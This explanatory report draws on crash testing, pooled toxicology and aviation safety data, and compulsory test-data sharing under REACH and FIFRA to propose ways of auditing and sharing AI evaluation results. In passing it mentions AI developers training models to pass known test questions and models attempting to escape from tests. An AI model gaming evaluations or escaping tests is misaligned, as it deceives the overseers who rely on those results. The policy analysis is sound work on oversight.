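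IIHS can't crash-test every car, so it also accepts some tests by carmakers. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) sets out the terms as of that October. The carmaker submits video, photographs, measurements of the damage and readings from the dummy's sensors. IIHS keeps only summary figures for publication and destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating. A carmaker with a record of good results can use this route for more tests than a newcomer.

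IIHS uses spot checks to verify the tests that carmakers submit. Its *Jeep Wrangler tips over in crash test despite modifications* (2022) recounts how Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, submitted a test in which a 2019 Wrangler stayed upright. When IIHS crashed one itself as part of an audit, the car tipped onto its side, and it tipped again in a retest the company requested. The company's test may have been honest, since two crashes of the same model can differ, but without the audit nobody outside would have known about the problem.

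Stellantis changed the design, but the 2022 model tipped over too. Only Wranglers built after October 2025 stay upright, according to IIHS's *Jeep Wrangler modifications solve crash-test tipping issue* (2026). IIHS could publish a mediocre rating and withhold its safety award, but it could not stop sales in the meantime.

AI evaluators could adopt the same mixture of company tests and surprise checks. A developer would run the routine evaluations and give the full records to an outside body, which would repeat a few of the evaluations, chosen at random. That body would need its own access to the model, which evaluators often lack.

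### The small-overlap test

By 2012, virtually every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. People were still dying in those cars, so IIHS studied the crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers were small-overlap crashes, in which only the front corner hits something, such as a tree or another car. The main beams that absorb a frontal impact lie further in, so a corner impact can bypass them and crush the space around the driver.

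IIHS introduced a test for this that year. A car is driven at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that covers 25% of the car's width on the driver's side. Engineers measure how far the structure intrudes into the driver's space, estimate likely injuries from the dummy's sensors, and assess how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS publishes the full procedure, so any carmaker can run the test itself beforehand.

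About 10% of the first cars in the small overlap front crash test earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by March 2023 virtually every car the institute tested was rated good. No law required the improvement, but carmakers wanted the institute's Top Safety Pick award, which depends on a good rating, and they knew that customers consult the results.

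IIHS replaces or drops a test once it stops separating good cars from bad. It introduced a faster side test with a heavier barrier after most cars were doing well in the original. It dropped its roof test in 2022 because nearly every car passed and federal rules had become almost as strict. A laboratory paid per certificate would have less reason to drop a test that all its clients pass.

### Designing to the test

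Carmakers sometimes made only part of the car safer. In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that one would have rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. On the 2014 Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely.

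IIHS was partly responsible, because it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant fixing more cars quickly, according to its research chief, David Zuby. IIHS also repeated the older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Its researchers thought this was because carmakers sell many of the same models in countries that drive on the left, where other organisations run that test on what is the passenger's side in America. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so nobody had been testing the passenger's side of American cars in that kind of crash.

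IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. None of the midsize cars in its first round had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), though these were different models from the SUVs, so the results are not a before-and-after comparison. By 2023, almost every car IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. The gap between the two sides took about ten years to close after the original test began, which is a long time by the standards of AI.

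IIHS can publish its test procedure because even a carmaker that cares only about its rating has to build a car that protects a driver in a real corner impact. But an AI developer that knew the questions in a test could train a model to pass without making it safer.

### Effects on real deaths

The 2023 IIHS study compared driver death rates in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. Drivers of cars rated good in the small-overlap test were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for the type and weight of the car and the driver's age and sex. Drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely to die than those in cars rated poor. For cars rated marginal, the difference was 5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

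The crash records didn't identify small-overlap impacts, so the study included all frontal crashes. The benefit in small-overlap impacts is therefore probably larger than 12%. Carmakers that improved their small-overlap ratings may also have made their cars safer in other ways, which would make the test look more effective than it was.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, tried to estimate the effect of the institute's main crash tests. They used this formula for each year:

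lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

F is the number of deaths in rated cars that year. E is the fraction by which the death rate is lower in cars rated good than in the others. G is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the test began. If 1,000 people died, cars rated good had a 20% lower death rate and their share had risen from 10% to 60%, the formula gives about 114 lives saved.

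| Test | Introduced | Estimated lives saved, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap (40% of the width) | 1995 | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 |

The total is about 48,000 lives saved, worth $538 billion at the government's valuation of a life. Insurers had contributed $600 million to the two institutes, so Schumacher and colleagues claim a return of nearly 900 to one.

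That ratio is too generous. It leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger cars, and it is calculated as if the share of good cars would never have risen without the tests. Federal rules and a government rating programme were also pushing carmakers to make safer cars. Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate these influences by comparing cars that already had airbags and stability control, but they did not adjust for drivers' ages or the weight of the cars. A federal study from 2024 generally did not estimate how many lives either rating programme saved, because it had already counted many of the same improvements elsewhere. The new estimate also comes from the institute's own staff and has not been peer reviewed.

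Even if the tests caused only a tenth of the improvement, the benefit would be about 90 times what the insurers spent. The tests were almost certainly worth many times what they cost the insurers, though counting carmakers' spending as well would lower the return to society as a whole.

Better ratings did not guarantee fewer deaths overall. Among 2011 models, 28 drivers died per million cars registered for a year. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high among small cars* gives a rate of 36 for 2017 models. IIHS notes that total traffic deaths also rose over this period. Crash tests don't measure speeding, drinking or the mix of cars on the road, which can outweigh the benefit of a stronger door pillar.

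### What the insurer model needs

Insurer-funded testing depends on losses that somebody can measure and has to pay for. A car crash produces a repair bill, a medical bill and often a legal claim, and the insurer sees all of them. Some harms from AI, such as a company's losses from a hacked network, could produce similar claims. Insurers are less likely to pay for tests of dangers to people who have no claim against any policy, which is why some proposals would require AI developers to carry insurance.

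They also need many incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference in death rates, researchers would need about 1,000 deaths in poorly rated cars and 900 in an equally large group of cars rated good. Enough people die on American roads to make this possible. Nobody could validate a test for engineered pathogens by comparing death rates, or would want the deaths that would require. Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, proposes an AI body modelled on IIHS but accepts that crashes are immediate and visible, while AI harms may build up over years. Nuclear insurers, who also have few accidents to learn from, rely partly on inspections by the industry's own body.

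Finally, the testers must be able to get the product without the maker's permission. Anyone can buy a Jeep and crash-test it. An evaluator can pay to use a released AI model, but only on the developer's terms, and unreleased models aren't for sale. IIHS can wait until a car reaches the dealers, because a badly designed car harms people one crash at a time and a poor rating can still help the next buyer. A test after release could come too late for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic.

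## Intermediaries that hold competitors' data: toxicology and aviation

Insurers can judge cars because their claims cover thousands of crashes. A single drug company or airline may see only a few failures of a given kind, and competitors that have seen more don't want to show their records. A broker can hold everyone's records and pass on only what the owners have agreed to share. European drug companies have used one to pool the results of animal tests, and American airlines use one to combine data recorded on their flights.

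### Pooling animal tests

Drug companies test new compounds on animals before giving them to people. They rarely publish the results for compounds that fail, partly because they may still be working on similar ones and don't want to reveal the chemistry. If a compound failed because it damaged the liver, another company may then develop a similar one and find the same damage in its own tests.

The eTOX project, which ran from 2010 to 2016, tried to prevent some of this repetition. The European Union and the drug industry sponsored it jointly. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 drug companies among the participants, including Bayer, Novartis and Pfizer, and puts total funding at €18.7 million.

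The companies chose Lhasa Limited, a British charity that already had a searchable toxicology database, to hold the data. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* explains that Lhasa had earlier held companies' data on impurities that might cause mutations and on excipients, the inactive ingredients in a medicine. Drug companies had therefore already seen it keep less valuable data confidential.

Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe what happened to each old test report:

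1. The company decided internally whether it could share the report.
2. The company, or a contractor it hired, copied the findings into a standard format. Most reports existed only on paper or as scans.
3. The company checked the copy and sent it to Lhasa over a secure connection, with confidential material in a separate file.
4. Lhasa checked the entries for errors and loaded them, keeping the confidential files in a database of their own.
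5. Specialists matched each company's wording to a common vocabulary, and a second scientist confirmed every match.

The matching took a lot of work because pathologists at different companies describe the same damage in different words. By August 2014 the specialists had matched more than 8 million entries.

Companies wanted above all to hide their compounds' chemical structures, so eTOX let them share test results without the structures. Each company sorted its own data into four classes.

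| Class | What other participants could see | Who could see the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Structure and results | Anyone who asked |
| Non-confidential | Structure and results | All participants |
| Confidential | Results only | The owner, Lhasa, and model builders who had signed a secrecy agreement |
| Private | Nothing | The owner |

Even private data had a use, because a company could check the project's predictions against it without showing it to anyone.

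The database grew slowly at first. At the end of 2012, nearly three years into the project, it covered 160 substances and only half the companies had contributed. By August 2014 it held findings from 3,046 reports on 1,403 substances, 37% of them confidential.

### What the drug companies got back

A company with a new compound could search the database for the same or a similar structure and see how that compound had affected test animals, a comparison toxicologists call read-across. The search could not find compounds whose structures Lhasa was hiding, so it might miss the closest match.

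The masked results were still useful for studying the tests themselves. Briggs and colleagues used the pool to study how well changes in an animal's blood indicate liver damage. Their version covered 1,214 compounds and lacked structures for 477 of them, but they only needed to know whether each compound had changed the blood and harmed the liver. AI developers could similarly share results without revealing which model each came from, and still learn whether a cheap written test predicts the outcome of an expensive laboratory trial.

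Most of the pooled data came from rats given a compound by mouth, and the companies contributed mainly studies of four weeks or less. Cases and colleagues warn that researchers can't directly compare effects seen at different doses or in different species. A model built from these data would probably predict short-term harm in rats better than harm that takes years to develop in people.

Several companies were using the database to assess new compounds by 2014. *Unlocking the potential of in silico chemical safety assessment*, a report on a symposium, later cited eTOX as a successful example of sharing commercially sensitive data, though at a cost. This is good evidence that competitors will share test results through a broker, but it does not show how many failed drugs or animal tests sharing prevented.

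A successor project, eTRANSAFE, began in 2017 and aimed to connect animal results with effects in people. Lhasa took part again, and its staff co-wrote *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021). Another paper from the project, *eTRANSAFE*, offers guidelines to help scientists overcome their companies' internal resistance to sharing data. Yet a lot of animal data was still in individual companies' archives in 2025, according to *PretoxTM*, which describes software that automatically extracts findings from old reports. Such software could make sharing cheaper, but companies would still have to agree to share.

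### Reporting mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. A crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The FAA, which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report hazards. Many pilots did not trust the agency with their mistakes because it could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

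Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts may call the person who sent a report for more details. They then remove everything that identifies the people and companies involved and return the part of the form with the sender's name on it, stamped with the date. NASA sends warnings about urgent hazards and publishes many of the anonymous reports. NASA (2021) describes the system as voluntary, confidential, independent and non-punitive.

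The law gives people an incentive to report. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, although the scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can also usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, unless the FAA has found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate using other evidence and record that the pilot broke the rule.

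Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard but can't measure how common it is. A hundred reports about one runway might mean that the runway is dangerous or that the pilots who use it are unusually conscientious about reporting.

### Combining airlines' flight data

In October 2007 the FAA and the airlines launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which also uses data that aircraft record automatically, such as speed, height and control settings. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, holds and analyses the airlines' data.

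*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) describes the rules for sharing airlines' safety data. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE and removes the names of the crew and company before sending its data. MITRE combines the data with public sources such as radar and weather records. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis. The findings on airliners go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government and industry group that decides whether action is needed.

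Each airline also gets benchmarks for comparing its own flights with an anonymous average. ASIAS promises on its website that participants keep ownership of their data and that no other participant can look at the data directly. In 2024 ASIAS became part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team, a wider group now responsible for protecting participants' trust.

The FAA has agreed not to use the confidential data to inspect individual airlines. Its regulations also bar it from using recordings from an approved flight-data programme to punish an airline or its crews, except for crimes and deliberate acts. A federal statute lets the agency withhold voluntarily supplied safety information from the public.

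The data-sharing rules of CANSO (2024), the international association of air traffic control organisations, also prohibit commercial, competitive and legal uses. AI developers would probably care about those uses as much as about punishment. A rival's sales staff and anyone planning to sue would be interested in a list of times when a model nearly escaped from a test.

ASIAS now covers nearly all American airline flights. It began with seven airlines according to its history page, 11 according to the 2013 audit, and only four according to McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. The auditors counted 44 airlines in 2013, accounting for 95% of flights. In a follow-up, DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) counted 41 airlines, accounting for 99%. More than 220 operators have now signed up, including operators of business aircraft and helicopters.

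### Hazards that appear only in pooled data

One early ASIAS study examined warnings that an aircraft was about to hit the ground. Pilots in Northern California had reported a growing number that seemed wrong or too cautious. McCollum explains that pilots who hear too many false alarms may ignore a real one. MITRE combined several kinds of data to identify what was triggering the warnings, then found other places in the country where they were common. CAST adopted three safety measures as a result.

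A 2021 study of instrument landing systems, which guide aircraft to a runway with radio signals, depended even more on pooling. According to the history page, MITRE could study abnormalities in these systems only because it had linked different kinds of data about the same flights. The airlines agreed to this linking only in 2015, eight years after they started sharing data. After the study, the FAA issued a warning.

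Rare faults are much easier to notice when airlines pool their data. Suppose that ten airlines each make 10,000 landings a year at the same airport, that a fault affects one landing in 10,000, and that analysts start to investigate after five cases. Each airline would see one case a year on average and have about a 0.4% chance of seeing five or more. The chance that at least one of the ten airlines would see five or more is below 4%. With pooled data, analysts would see ten cases a year on average and have a 97% chance of seeing at least five.

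This arithmetic works only if everyone records the fault in the same way. The 2013 auditors found that airlines sorted similar reports into different categories, so MITRE had to translate them into a common vocabulary, much as the toxicologists did.

### Whether sharing made flying safer

McCollum credits CAST with cutting the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% in its first ten years. The dates don't support citing this figure in praise of ASIAS, as people sometimes do, because CAST announced the improvement in 2007, the year ASIAS began. MITRE (2021) measures the same improvement from 1998 to 2008, which would still leave ASIAS very little time to contribute.

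CAST itself relied on another kind of sharing, in which members studied past accidents together and agreed on ways to prevent them. This may well have saved lives, but MITRE also credits newer aircraft, better air traffic management and regulation, and airlines would have bought many of those aircraft anyway. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers could compare airlines that joined early with similar airlines that joined late, but they would have to account for the possibility that careful airlines join first. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

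The period after 2007 is not much easier to interpret. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, but such crashes were already rare. An airline industry that averaged four per decade would have a 24% chance of having two or fewer in a given decade even if safety didn't improve, so an apparent halving could easily be luck.

Individual changes provide better evidence. In Denver, aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off collision alarms. ASIAS analysed the risk for a team from the FAA and industry, and in 2022 the team adopted a new approach to one of the runways at an angle of three degrees. Cases like this show that pooled data can lead to safer procedures, but not how many accidents those procedures have prevented.

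### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, chaired by Jennifer Homendy, investigated the collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes several datasets that had shown the danger beforehand.

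Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. Pilots also filed 85 reports of close calls there in less than five years. ASIAS had access to the distance measurements but was not actively monitoring them.

PSA belonged to ASIAS but could not see those measurements, and the Army did not take part. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. Removing names from shared data makes it harder to warn the organisations involved, so a broker needs some way to contact them privately.

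Nobody had agreed on what counted as too close for aircraft, either. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the first estimates ASIAS gave investigators conflicted with later ones.

Better sharing might not have been enough, because the FAA had access to more of the data than anyone else and still missed the risk. Its controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near collision in 2013, but their superiors did not adopt the idea. The safety board now wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would let outsiders look for dangers that the FAA and ASIAS overlook.

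### Hiding who sent what

eTOX masked the compound, NASA removes the reporter's identity, and airlines remove their own names before MITRE receives their data. A broker can also publish only totals or averages, but these can give contributors away when there are few of them. If n companies of equal size have an average rate m, a company that knows its own rate x can work out the average for the others:

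average of the others = (n × m − x) / (n − 1).

Suppose two AI developers pool data on how often their models try to escape from tests, and each sees only the average. If one had four attempts per 1,000 runs and the average is seven, it can work out that the other had ten. With six developers, it could work out only the average of the other five.

Changes in membership can also reveal a member's confidential figure. If five developers average six attempts and the average rises to seven when a sixth joins, the newcomer must have had 12, assuming the others' figures stayed the same. A broker can reduce this risk by updating the average only after several changes.

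Written reports are harder to disguise, because an expert may recognise the model from a description of an unusual failure. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, removing names would protect them less than it protects the operators in ASIAS. The developers would have to rely more on contracts that restrict what anyone may do with the information.

### What makes a broker trustworthy

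Contributors need to know that the broker won't compete with them. Lhasa doesn't develop drugs, and MITRE doesn't build or fly airliners. Non-profit status helps, but MITRE recalls in an article on its data-sharing work that it also had to show participants it could protect their data and find safety problems they could fix. It has since used the same model to detect health insurance fraud and study car safety.

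The broker should also have no power to punish contributors. NASA meets this condition easily. MITRE can't punish airlines either, but it works for the FAA, which can punish them and pays for ASIAS. Airlines therefore depend on rules that keep their data away from inspectors. McCollum reports that the FAA plans to modernise and move the system, but doesn't say whether the confidential data would leave MITRE. If the FAA held the data itself, airlines would have to rely even more on its promises.

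Everyone who sees a report, including the reporter's employer, has to respect the limits on its use. According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, American and Delta dropped out of a programme in which pilots report mistakes to their airline and the FAA, after union leaders complained that pilots who came forward were unfairly punished. ASIAS uses reports from this programme, so a dispute inside one airline can reduce what the whole industry learns. An AI broker would likewise need developers to protect employees who report a failed test.

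It can help if someone other than the broker writes the rules. For a trial of data sharing in Asia and the Pacific, the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation wrote the rules and MITRE handled the technical work. An AI broker that also sold evaluations could not offer the same reassurance, because it would have an interest in both the rules and the results.

### What the arrangement costs

The limits that encourage companies to contribute also restrict what regulators can do with the data. In the 2013 audit, 74% of the 292 FAA inspectors and analysts who said they knew something about ASIAS thought that seeing national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight. An inspector who knew that a problem was spreading among other airlines could look for it at the one they supervised. The FAA planned to provide some trend data to its staff in 2010, but inspectors still lacked access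 to national trends in 2021.

Outsiders have even less chance to check a broker's work. A researcher can't repeat MITRE's analysis without the airlines' data, and can't see what MITRE decided not to investigate. Investigators could demand records after the Washington collision, but by then it was very late to discover that nobody had been monitoring the risk.

Contributors also decide what to send. One airline told the 2013 auditors that it captured only about 60% to 75% of its flight data each month because it lacked staff to download the rest. At the time, ASIAS had recordings from about 41% of airline flights, and none for some types of aircraft that made more than 100,000 flights a year. In eTOX, companies chose which reports to clear. Lhasa could correct a badly copied report but could not detect one that a company had left in its archive.

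A break-in at Lhasa could also have exposed hidden structures from several competitors at once, which is a good reason to keep those structures in a separate database. Airlines remove names before they send data to MITRE, which is safer still because the names can't be stolen from MITRE. Secure enclaves could reduce the need to trust a broker's staff with the data.

These intermediaries need funding, and their benefits are hard to measure. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the government had spent tens of millions of dollars on ASIAS and wanted another $15 million for 2014. AI developers could afford that, but money would not solve the problem of missing contributors, since neither ASIAS nor MITRE could make the Army join.

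## Compulsory sharing of test results: chemicals and pesticides

A government that decides who may sell a product can make companies contribute data, which a broker can't do. Companies need safety data to sell most chemicals in the European Union and any pesticide in the United States. In both places, the law lets a newcomer rely on tests that a competitor has already done, in return for a payment called data compensation. If the payment is too low, every company has a reason to wait for somebody else to do the testing, and if it is too high, newcomers stay out of the market or repeat the tests.

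### One registration per chemical in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, requires companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. The data required increase with volume, from a few basic tests at one tonne to long-term animal studies at the highest volumes. REACH allows new tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort and forbids companies to repeat old ones.

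A company that wants to sell a substance others have already registered goes through these steps:

1. It asks ECHA whether anyone has registered the substance, and ECHA puts it in touch with the earlier registrants.
2. Under Article 27, on sharing existing data, it must ask them for the results of any vertebrate tests it needs, and may ask for other results. Both sides have to "make every effort" to agree on terms.
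3. It usually buys a letter of access, which lets it refer to the earlier studies without owning them.
4. It joins the existing registration and adds its own details, such as how much it sells.

One company, the lead registrant, submits the shared hazard data for the whole group. A member can file some data separately, for example if filing jointly would reveal a commercial secret, but its file stays part of the same registration and the member still can't repeat an animal test. Twelve years after a company submits a study, others can use the summary to register without paying for it.

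If negotiations over the price of a letter of access fail, ECHA examines how hard each side tried to reach an agreement, but it does not set the price itself. If it finds for the newcomer, it can let them refer to the data, and the owner can then claim a share of the cost in a national court. An owner therefore can't keep a newcomer out indefinitely by arguing about price. The newcomer has to negotiate seriously too. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm, describes a claim that ECHA rejected as premature because the company had asked for a cost breakdown only 12 days earlier.

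### Ten years alone, then paid sharing

American pesticide law gives the first tester more protection. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a company to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. If the pesticide contains a new active ingredient, other companies need the data owner's permission to rely on the data behind its registration for the first ten years. After that, they can rely on the data if they offer to pay, until 15 years after the owner submitted them. Anyone can then use the data without paying.

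The exclusive-use period starts when EPA registers the product, while the compensation period starts when the company submits its data. If a company submits its data in 2030 and EPA registers the product in 2032, the company has exclusive use until 2042 and a right to payment until 2045. Data on older active ingredients get only the 15 years of compensation. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021) applies the compensation rules to new products, new uses of existing products and the periodic review of old ones, but exempts emergency uses.

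Congress reached this arrangement after a first attempt failed. A 1972 law let rivals rely on each other's data for a fee, but EPA had to set the fee if the companies could not agree, and the law exempted trade secrets without defining them. Large manufacturers argued that their safety data were trade secrets, and several courts agreed. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985).

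In 1978 Congress decided that health and safety data would no longer count as trade secrets when a newcomer wanted to use another company's data to register a pesticide. It also removed EPA from disputes over payment. If the newcomer and the data's owner have not agreed on payment within 90 days of the newcomer's offer, either can demand binding arbitration. A newcomer that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration, and an owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. EPA does not delay the registration during the dispute. The idea of arbitration came from talks between the major manufacturers and the smaller companies that wanted to use their data.

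The 1978 law also gave the public access to the safety data. It excluded representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies, who could have used the data to register competing products abroad without paying for it.

### Why the Supreme Court allowed it

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data it submitted to EPA, and argued that the government was giving its property to competitors. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that secret test data could be property. Whether EPA had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data, and that varied with the date:

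- **Before 22 October 1972**, no law promised that EPA would keep the data from being used for rivals' applications, so there was no taking.
- **From then until 30 September 1978**, the law promised to protect trade secrets. Using them for a rival could be a taking, and if arbitration paid Monsanto too little, it could claim the rest from the government.
- **After that**, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data in exchange for the right to sell its products, so there was no taking.

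Monsanto also argued that the scheme served private companies, not the public. The Court answered that Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and help new competitors enter the market, which was a public purpose even though competitors benefited most directly.

Thirteen large companies then challenged the arbitration system, arguing that only a court could decide how much one company owed another. The Court rejected this argument in *Union Carbide*. It reasoned that the right to payment came from a federal programme to protect public health, and that Congress could have had EPA charge newcomers a fee and subsidise the original testers. Congress could therefore leave the valuation to arbitrators, with judges stepping in for fraud or misconduct. The Court did not decide whether the law was too vague about how to calculate the payment.

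Following *Monsanto*, a legislature that wanted AI developers to share test data could announce the terms before collecting any. But the Supreme Court has since narrowed the argument that companies voluntarily exchange their data for permission to sell. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government could not demand part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of selling raisins, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A court would have to decide whether AI models are more like raisins or dangerous pesticides.

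### Dividing the bill

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, share a set of tests that cost $1.2 million. The figures in this example are invented. The companies could split the bill equally or in proportion to sales. Later a fourth company, D, joins, and the others' sales stay the same.

| Company | Annual sales | Equal shares, before D | Equal shares, after D | Shares by sales, before D | Shares by sales, after D |
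|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | $400,000 | $300,000 | $720,000 | $576,000 |
| B | $30 million | $400,000 | $300,000 | $360,000 | $288,000 |
| C | $10 million | $400,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 | $96,000 |
| D | $25 million | – | $300,000 | – | $240,000 |

If the companies split the cost equally, C pays 4% of a year's sales and A pays less than 1%. Splitting it in proportion to sales means each pays 1.2%, but they have to reveal their sales to somebody and decide what to do when those sales change.

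When D joins under equal shares, it pays $300,000, and the other three should each get $100,000 of that. If A is the lead registrant and keeps the whole payment, A will have paid a net $100,000 for the tests, while B and C will have paid $400,000 each.

D also gains by joining late. If it pays its $300,000 eight years after the others and money earns 5% a year, that is equivalent to paying only about $203,000 when they did. It has also avoided the risk that the tests would show the chemical to be too dangerous to sell. Arbitrators can add interest or adjust for inflation, but the risk is harder to price.

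The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) now deals with most of these points. It requires companies to list the cost of each study and each administrative expense, agree how to share these costs, and provide for refunds when another company joins later. If they can't agree, each pays an equal share. A company pays only for data it needs for its own registration. If $900,000 of the $1.2 million went on a study required only for large sellers, and D sold too little to need it, D would pay a quarter of the other $300,000, or $75,000.

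FIFRA contains no formula for compensation, so arbitrators have reached different answers. In the first case, the chemical company PPG had relied on data from its competitor Stauffer to sell a weedkiller called butylate. In 1983 the arbitrators ordered PPG to pay half of Stauffer's direct testing costs, or $1,465,000, and a royalty of 15 cents on every pound it sold until 1992, according to *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The royalty reflected the value of entering the market early. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a 1986 law review article, reports that the data let PPG start selling five years sooner, which the arbitrators valued at about $14 million. Stauffer thought the award was about $50 million too low.

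The article argues that arbitrators should divide only the cost of the tests, because Congress wanted to help new competitors and a newcomer has no reason to start early if it must hand over everything it gains by doing so. Owners reply that a rival gains far more than the price of a few studies. Both arguments have some force, but the owners' argument is weaker for newer pesticides, because the company that tested first is already rewarded with ten years without competition. Butylate was too old to qualify for that protection, so a royalty is easier to defend in Stauffer's case.

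A later panel based its award only on the cost of the studies. Griffin, a pesticide company, relied on 118 studies by its competitor Cheminova to register products containing the insecticide malathion. Griffin wanted to pay less because it had a smaller share of the market. The arbitrators instead considered its opportunity to compete, divided the costs almost equally and awarded Cheminova $13,264,090, or about $112,000 per study. In *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia confirmed the award and held that courts could enforce such decisions. In a case over the weedkiller atrazine, the companies did divide the costs by market share, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*.

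Griffin began selling malathion in 1998, and the award came in June 2001, after about 18 months of arbitration. Because a product can be registered before the price of the data is settled, a newcomer can use a competitor's data for years before paying. The newcomer also takes a risk, because it may have no idea what the data's owner will demand, as the law firm's *Think Before You Cite* warns.

### What compulsory sharing has achieved

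Nobody seems to have counted how many tests these laws have prevented, but the European registrations give a rough idea of the scale. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for about 21,500 substances, or about four per substance. If each company had needed its own animal studies, many would certainly have been repeated. But this doesn't mean that sharing avoided three-quarters of all tests, because many studies already existed, some companies would have pooled their data anyway, and small sellers need fewer tests.

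The Commission acknowledged in its 2016 regulation that data sharing had worked less well than expected, which particularly disadvantaged small and medium-sized firms. A small importer often has to deal with a group of large competitors that have already agreed the price among themselves. In the first 25 REACH disputes that ECHA published, the common complaints were missing cost breakdowns, prices set without regard to how much a company sold, and unexplained annual increases, according to Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions*. In one case that ECHA (2017) decided, the newcomer had repeatedly asked the data owner to itemise its costs and explain how refunds would work.

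Twenty-five disputes is very few among tens of thousands of registrations. Most companies may have been satisfied, but some small firms with a deadline approaching may have chosen to overpay rather than spend months collecting letters to prove that they had negotiated properly. ECHA's list of decisions for 2014 to 2016 includes wins for newcomers who faced unexplained price rises or had no prospect of a refund, as well as several losses.

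Data owners have feared that compulsory sharing would discourage research. In *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, a pesticide maker claimed that companies would stop investing in new products if rivals could register products using their data. The Supreme Court noted in 1984 that Monsanto had kept expanding its research after 1978. This is weak evidence because it covers one company over a few years, and Monsanto had ten years of exclusive use of the data for its new ingredients. REACH has no such period, so it gives less protection to a company deciding whether to test something new.

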